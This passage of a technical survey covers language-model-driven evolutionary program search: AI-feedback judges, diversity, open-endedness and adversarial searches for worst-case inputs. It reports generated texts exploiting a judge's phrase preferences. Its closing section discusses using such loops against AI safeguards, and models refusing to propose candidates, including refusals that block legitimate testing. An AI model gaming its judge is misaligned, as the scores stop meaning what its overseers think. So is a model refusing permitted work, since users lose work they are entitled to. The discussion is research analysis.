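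The user of this method still has to name the axes of variety. A search that varies genre will not explore first-person and third-person narration unless the user adds that axis. When the axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories neglected the interaction between the two characters. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests that a language model could propose axes that people would care about, so that the user no longer has to specify them. The idea comes from OMNI, a 2023 paper by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, which uses language models to judge what people would find interesting. Its 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, applies the approach to environments written as code.

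### How well the judges matched people

In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, the model sorted texts into categories about as reliably as a second human rater. It agreed with a human rater 73% of the time, as often as two raters agreed with each other. When both raters agreed, the model matched them 82% of the time. The raters, who were the paper's authors and some colleagues, made 280 assessments, two for each text.

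Its quality ratings also followed human ratings over most of their range, but the two were unrelated among texts it rated between 0.995 and 1. This is a serious problem for MAP-Elites, which keeps the highest-rated text in each cell and so tends to collect texts from that range. The paper suggests that some texts may have exploited the judge's preference for certain phrases.

A cruder judge failed more obviously. It converted each text into a list of numbers and scored the text by how close these were to the numbers for a phrase describing the topic, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The best-scoring texts ended up very similar to that phrase, because copying it was the simplest way to score well.

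Another test shows how much the main method depended on human preparation. The search normally started from three example texts chosen by people. Without them, any fall in the model's own scores was within the variation between runs, but the human version of the score halved, from 0.772 to 0.383. A user who saw only the model's scores could have concluded that the examples were unnecessary.

### One prior at both ends

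These searches are a hard case for retargeting because the same language model may both write the candidates and judge them. In the idealised search described earlier, selection favours programs with a high value of f(x) + (1/β) · ln π(x), where π(x) is how often the model's unselected edits lead to x and β is the strictness of selection. Suppose the judge also likes what the model tends to write, so that its rating is

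f(x) = r(x) + λ · ln π(x)

where r(x) is how well x meets the judge's instructions and λ is the strength of the extra preference. The search then favours high values of

r(x) + (λ + 1/β) · ln π(x)

Stricter selection reduces 1/β but does not change λ. If the model writes one style 1,000 times as often as another and λ is 0.2, the familiar style has an advantage of 0.2 × ln 1,000, or about 1.4 points, however strict the selection. A new prompt for the judge changes r(x) but not this advantage. A judge from a different model family might share less of the preference, though two models trained on similar text could still share much of it.

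The value of λ for real judges is an open question here, but the poetry experiment in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* shows a related problem. GPT-4 wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them by five genres and five tones. The writing prompt initially asked only for a genre and tone different from those of the parent poem. The search left some cells unfilled, including limericks, even though any limerick would have been accepted into an empty limerick cell. The researchers then named a random genre and tone in each writing prompt. This helped, but the search did only about as well as asking GPT-4 directly for poems of random genres and tones, without evolution. The improvement therefore came mostly through the description channel rather than the selection channel, although the search did better with an older version of GPT-4.

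Changing the judge's prompt can also make a search look more successful than it is. In one test on the stories, the researchers added worked examples to the judge's genre prompt. Agreement with human raters fell from 80% without examples to 50% with two, 67% with four and 57% with eight. The disagreements were mostly over stories that the judge called romances and people tended to call horror or neutral. By the judge's ratings, the search covered the whole range from romance to horror, but readers found a narrower range. Human ratings of the stories' quality did rise, from 3.4 to about 4 with four or eight examples, but the examples were meant to improve the judgement of genre. The samples were small, and the models date from 2023.

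When a user changes the judge prompt, the judge's scores can rise because the search produces different texts or because the judge now describes similar texts differently. To find out whether the new prompt has redirected the search, the user therefore needs people, or at least an unrelated model, to assess the results.

### Diversity as a means to a higher score

Most program searches are instead designed to find one program with the highest possible score. They use novelty only as a means to that goal, keeping unusual programs because these may lead to the highest-scoring one.

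This provably helps on some problems. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that has the same population size and mutations but keeps only the highest scorers. One task was to choose at most k items, such as sensor locations, where each extra item adds less value as the set grows. MAP-Elites, using the number of items as the descriptor, takes only polynomial time on average to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. On some instances, the other algorithm takes exponential time to reach about half. MAP-Elites keeps the best set of each size, so it can build a good large set from a good small one. The other algorithm may lose the small sets, because larger ones usually score higher.

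These are worst-case results for mutations that flip bits at random. A language model can change several parts of a program together, so it may need fewer intermediate steps.

Lange and colleagues tested two ways of encouraging variety in ShinkaEvolve, which searches with language models. One changes how parents are chosen, by multiplying a weight based on a program's score by 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of offspring the program already has. A program without offspring is therefore ten times as likely to become a parent as one with the same score and nine offspring. This rule did better than always editing the best program, a strategy that improved quickly at first and then stalled. Repeatedly editing the initial program did worst.

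The other is the filter for near-duplicates. Rejecting programs on similarity alone brought "substantial" gains, while adding a second check by the language model brought only "marginal" ones. Lange and colleagues plot these comparisons for circle packing but give no numbers for them in the text, so it is hard to say how large or reliable the gains are.

The filter also compares the code of programs, whereas novelty search compares what candidates do. Two programs can have different code but use the same method. When ShinkaEvolve started from strong solutions to programming contests, it improved them by about 2.3% on average but stayed close to their original algorithms. Rejecting near-copies saves evaluations but does not force the model to produce a new method.

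Beck and colleagues conclude that such mechanisms are unnecessary, since Hill Sampling did well on two of its three problems without them. But they tested adding the mechanisms only on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, where none helped. In separate runs that trained the model during the search, they raised the randomness of its output whenever the output became less varied. This preserved variety but did not significantly improve the best score.

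They chose the Erdős problem for these tests because it needs the fewest rounds of improvement. That makes it a weak test of diversity, which should help mainly by getting long searches out of dead ends. The problem about sums and differences of sets, where Hill Sampling fell short of AlphaEvolve, left more room for an unusual program to help.

The two studies seem to contradict each other on circle packing, since always editing the best program stalled in one and set a record in the other. Their different budgets may explain this. ShinkaEvolve's run had 150 generations, so 50 failures in a row would use up a third of it. Hill Sampling's record run drew 512 edits in every round, so 50 failures would be less than a tenth of one round. Near-duplicates would likewise waste much more of a short run than of a long one, where they are nearly harmless. The studies also used different models, so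 this explanation needs a direct test. Until then, the filter looks most worthwhile when each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute, as in training a neural network or running a long simulation.

### Whether these systems are open-ended

Researchers disagree about whether searches like these are *open-ended*, meaning that they could keep producing new things indefinitely. Lehman and Stanley use a simple definition, under which a system is open-ended if it keeps producing novel forms. They acknowledge that researchers more often require it to keep producing useful adaptations.

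Gideoni and colleagues argue that current program search systems are open-ended only in a "confined" sense, because people fix the most important parts of the problem. The search is open-ended in that a programming language can express any computation, so there is always another program to find. But the evaluator accepts only one kind of object as an answer, and for the uncertainty inequality, changing the kind of object it accepted improved the bound far more than any search had.

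This dispute is partly about definitions. A fixed space can be too large for any search to exhaust, and a search that keeps finding new programs in it qualifies under the simple definition. Gideoni and colleagues have the stronger argument about results, at least where several methods have already reached the same limit, because more novelty within the old formulation would not have produced the better bound.

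Behaviour descriptors also limit how many different behaviours a search can record. A robot can stop in only so many distinguishable places in a maze, and a grid of 1,728 cells can eventually fill up. Lehman and Stanley see such limits as an advantage, because they keep the search for novelty manageable. They also argue that once a search has used up the simple behaviours, it has to find more complex ones. This holds only while the descriptor can distinguish the complex behaviours from the simple ones. In the maze experiment, two robots that stop in the same place count as the same, even if one navigates much more cleverly.

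Lange and colleagues reserve the term "true open-endedness" for systems that generate their own objectives, which they leave to future work. Such a system could move beyond a fixed formulation by writing new evaluators and choosing new descriptors. It would also weaken the user's control over the goal. The user could still replace the first evaluator, but later evaluators would depend on which problems the model selected as worthwhile.

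## Searching for failures and attacks

Reversing the goal is a simpler change than letting a system generate its own objectives. The loop searches for inputs on which an algorithm performs badly, instead of trying to improve the algorithm.

When FunSearch evolved rules for online bin packing, the evaluator ran each new rule on fixed lists of items and counted the bins. To search for failures, the user fixes the rule and evolves the list. The number of bins no longer works as a score, because a program could raise it just by returning more items. The evaluator therefore measures the gap from the optimum:

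score = bins the rule uses / fewest bins possible

A score of 1 means that the rule did as well as possible.

Searching for failures requires a new seed program and a new description as well as reversing the sign of the score, because the program now produces an input instead of a rule. Success would therefore not show that the score alone redirected the search.

### A small bin-packing case

The Best Fit rule puts each arriving item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. Suppose each bin holds 6, and the items have sizes 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Two bins are enough, one for the 3s and one for the 2s. If the items arrive in random order, there are ten equally likely sequences of sizes. Best Fit uses two bins in four of them and three in the other six. For example, if a 3 arrives first and a 2 second, they share a bin and leave a gap of 1 that no item can fill. The average is 2.6 bins against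 a minimum of two, so the score is 1.3.

The same pattern works for larger bins. Let each bin hold m(m + 1), with m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m. Best Fit needs only two bins if the first m items all have the same size, which happens in m + 2 of the C(2m + 1, m) possible sequences. Otherwise it mixes the sizes and needs three. The score is therefore

3/2 − (m + 2) / (2 · C(2m + 1, m))

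| m | Bin capacity | Number of items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.300 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 1.429 |
| 4 | 20 | 9 | 1.476 |
| 5 | 30 | 11 | 1.492 |
| 6 | 42 | 13 | 1.498 |

The score ranks these five inputs, whereas a test of whether Best Fit ever wastes a bin would treat them all alike.

### Worst cases for standard algorithms

In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to find bad inputs for standard algorithms on four problems. For bin packing, their evaluator shuffled each list of items 10,000 times, ran Best Fit on every shuffle and divided the average number of bins by the optimal number. The seed program returned items of size 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for bins of size 1, which Best Fit always packs optimally.

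The model was asked to improve the score but never received the scoring function. The bin-packing program's description specified only a new list of items and did not mention difficulty. This suggests that selection provided most of the search's direction. The knapsack search is less clear. A comment in one evolved program mentions the quantity that the evaluator measured, so the model had either received or guessed part of the goal.

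FunSearch's best bin-packing list had 14 items, most of them in two groups of equal size, and scored about 1.498. The researchers removed the two odd items and adjusted the groups, which gave the pattern above. The 13-item version scored almost the same, but people could now prove that the score approaches 1.5 as m grows. The best earlier lower bound was 1.3, and mathematicians already knew that the ratio can't exceed 1.7.

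The table shows how far from the optimum each method pushed the algorithms. Local search here means randomly changing a list of numbers, without a language model.

| Problem | Best earlier bound | Local search | FunSearch | FunSearch and human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Gasoline problem | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |
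| Knapsack | 2 | 1.93 | 646.92 | no fixed limit |

In the clustering problem, the score compares the best nested grouping of a set of points with the best groupings that need not be nested. The gasoline problem asks where to place fuel canisters around a circular road so that a car can get around it with the smallest possible tank. Researchers had conjectured that one algorithm for this problem never does worse than twice the optimum, and the search refuted this for a version with several kinds of fuel.

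The knapsack result needed the most human work. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the packings that no other packing beats on both weight and profit. The score was the length of the longest intermediate list divided by the length of the final list. One evolved program returned 27 items with apparently arbitrary weights and profits. The researchers cut these down to a few repeated types, replaced some with powers of two, and proved that the ratio can outgrow any fixed power of the number of items. The algorithm's running time can therefore be far out of proportion to the size of its input and output. The search was useful even though a bug made the evaluator underestimate the length of some lists.

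People changed the evolved program for the gasoline problem only by removing the last element of each of its two lists. But they had started the search from the best known construction, which a person had devised. The score of 4.65 comes from a larger version of the new construction. Nikoleit and colleagues' calculations suggest that the ratio keeps growing, but they could not prove it.

Local search also beat the earlier bound on three of the four problems, and its score of 2.11 was enough to refute the gasoline conjecture. Part of the success may therefore be due to how little anyone had searched for such inputs before. Apart from the knapsack score, the language model's clearest advantage was that it produced regular inputs that people could understand and extend, whereas local search's best bin-packing list was 13 unrelated numbers.

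The seed program affected this regularity. When the seed built its list with a loop, the search started from a low score and kept improving. When the seed contained a fixed list of numbers, the model mostly replaced them with other numbers and did worse. When the seed was the best known construction, the search started from a high score but soon stopped improving.

FunSearch also failed on some targets. For Ward's method, another way of clustering points, neither FunSearch nor local search could rediscover the best known bad input from a trivial start.

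### Counterexamples to conjectures

A single counterexample disproves a mathematical conjecture about every object of some kind, and the evaluator can measure how close an object comes to being one. Sendov's conjecture, for example, states that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie within distance 1 of the origin in the complex plane, then every zero has a critical point, where the derivative is zero, within distance 1 of it. Georgiev and colleagues scored each polynomial by the largest distance from any zero to its nearest critical point, so a counterexample would score more than 1.

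The polynomial zⁿ − 1 scores exactly 1, because its zeros lie on the unit circle and its only critical point is at the origin. AlphaEvolve found this known example and some close to it, but nothing better. It also found no counterexample to conjectures by Schmeisser, Borcea, Smale, Crouzeix and Sidorenko. For two of these, the researchers penalised candidates that resembled known extreme cases, to push the search elsewhere. The failure to find counterexamples is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true, because a counterexample may be something the evolved programs would rarely construct.

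In one case, a failure to find counterexamples was informative. The de Bruin–Sharma problem asks for which numbers α and β the inequality

Σ|ξ|⁴ ≤ α · Σ|z|⁴ + β · (Σ|z|²)²

holds for every polynomial of a given degree whose zeros z add up to zero, where ξ stands for the critical points. The researchers believed that they knew all the valid pairs and asked AlphaEvolve to rule out the rest. It could not rule out some of them. For degree 5, they had expected that α must be at least 0.6 when β is 0, but the search could exclude only values below about 0.543.

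The researchers then noticed that they had not fully used the condition that the zeros sum to zero. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. The search exposed a mistake in their expectations, even though the evaluator did not contain the correct answer.

### Opponents that also evolve

Inputs on which an algorithm performs badly can also help in the search for better ones. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) used FunSearch on a traffic-engineering problem and tested candidates on inputs chosen to defeat a baseline algorithm. These inputs led to better algorithms than random inputs did. But they stayed the same throughout the search, so they might not reveal new weaknesses in later algorithms.

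In a contest, the opponent can adapt. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues studied this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and edited the warriors, and the evaluator ran the battles.

A warrior's score depends on how long it survives. In a battle with N warriors and T time steps, at each step the warriors still running share N/T points equally. Suppose two warriors fight for 80,000 steps and one crashes after 20,000. The loser gets 0.25 points and the winner 1.75. If the loser had lasted 40,000 steps, it would have scored 0.5. The evaluator can therefore rank even warriors that lose every battle.

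Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. They gave the model an explanation of the game and told it to improve the parent warrior, but gave it no battle results. Changing the opponent therefore changed the evaluator but not the instructions. This is close to retargeting the search through the score, although all the goals were similar.

The evolved warriors together beat 89.1% of the human ones and beat or tied with 96.3%. A human warrior counts as beaten if any evolved warrior beat it, so these totals don't show that each search adapted to its own opponent. On average, a single evolved warrior beat or tied with 27.9% of the human ones. If 294 evolved warriors each beat or tied with a random 28%, together they would beat or tie with almost all of them. A better test would compare how often each evolved warrior beats its own opponent with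 how often it beats the others.

In each round of the main experiment, the search evolved a warrior to fight the winners of earlier rounds, and the new winner joined those opponents for the next round. Across 96 runs, later winners did better on average against human-written warriors that they had not faced during the search. One exceptional warrior beat 80% of them.

Evolving warriors against only the latest winner can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Using up to ten earlier winners instead of one reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. Variety within each round also helped, since results became significantly worse when the researchers replaced the MAP-Elites archive with one that kept only a single warrior. This is better evidence for a diverse archive than the tests on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem.

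The winners from different runs also came to behave more alike, while their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to selection, which acts on behaviour, not code. That is plausible, but the language model was the same in every run and may have favoured certain strategies. Repeating the experiment with other models or with random mutations would help separate the two explanations.

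### When the model declines to propose

The search loop is often well suited to finding failures because they are easy to prove and measure. One bad input is enough to show that an algorithm can fail, whereas a good algorithm has to work on inputs that nobody tested. The size of the failure also provides a graded score. Finding the optimum for comparison often takes the most computation, which can limit the search to small inputs.

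However, an evaluator that is accurate and needs little compute can still fail to redirect the search. Researchers have also used similar loops against the safeguards of AI systems, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that such methods could help test systems before release. For these targets, the proposal model may refuse to write candidates that the evaluator would reward, because developers train many models to refuse harmful requests.

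A refusal contains no program, so the evaluator has nothing to run. If a model refuses nine requests in ten regardless of the candidate, the search needs about ten times as many samples. More samples don't help if the model refuses to write the candidates that would score highest, because the search still gets only the weaker ones.

Refusals could also become more common during a run, because the model may have more reason to decline as the candidates in the prompt come closer to a harmful goal. The scores would then stop rising even though better candidates exist, and a user could not distinguish this from an ordinary plateau by the scores alone. Researchers could measure the effect by recording the refusal rate at each stage and comparing it with the rate for a harmless goal of similar difficulty.

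Core War is not a good test of this because its warriors attack one another only on a simulated machine, in an artificial language. Kumar and colleagues mention no refusals. A model has even less reason to refuse to search for worst-case inputs for bin packing.

Refusal can also obstruct legitimate work. A developer testing a system for weaknesses may need the same candidates as an attacker. The evaluator gives those candidates the same score in both cases, but the proposal model may treat the two uses differently.

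A consistent refusal is the extreme case of the implicit objective described earlier. A hill climber that uses random mutations has no such refusals, although it may be too weak to find the same candidates. The evaluator therefore doesn't fully determine which goals a search can pursue, because the people who trained the model have already excluded some. This limit comes from the model rather than the loop, so another model may exclude different goals.
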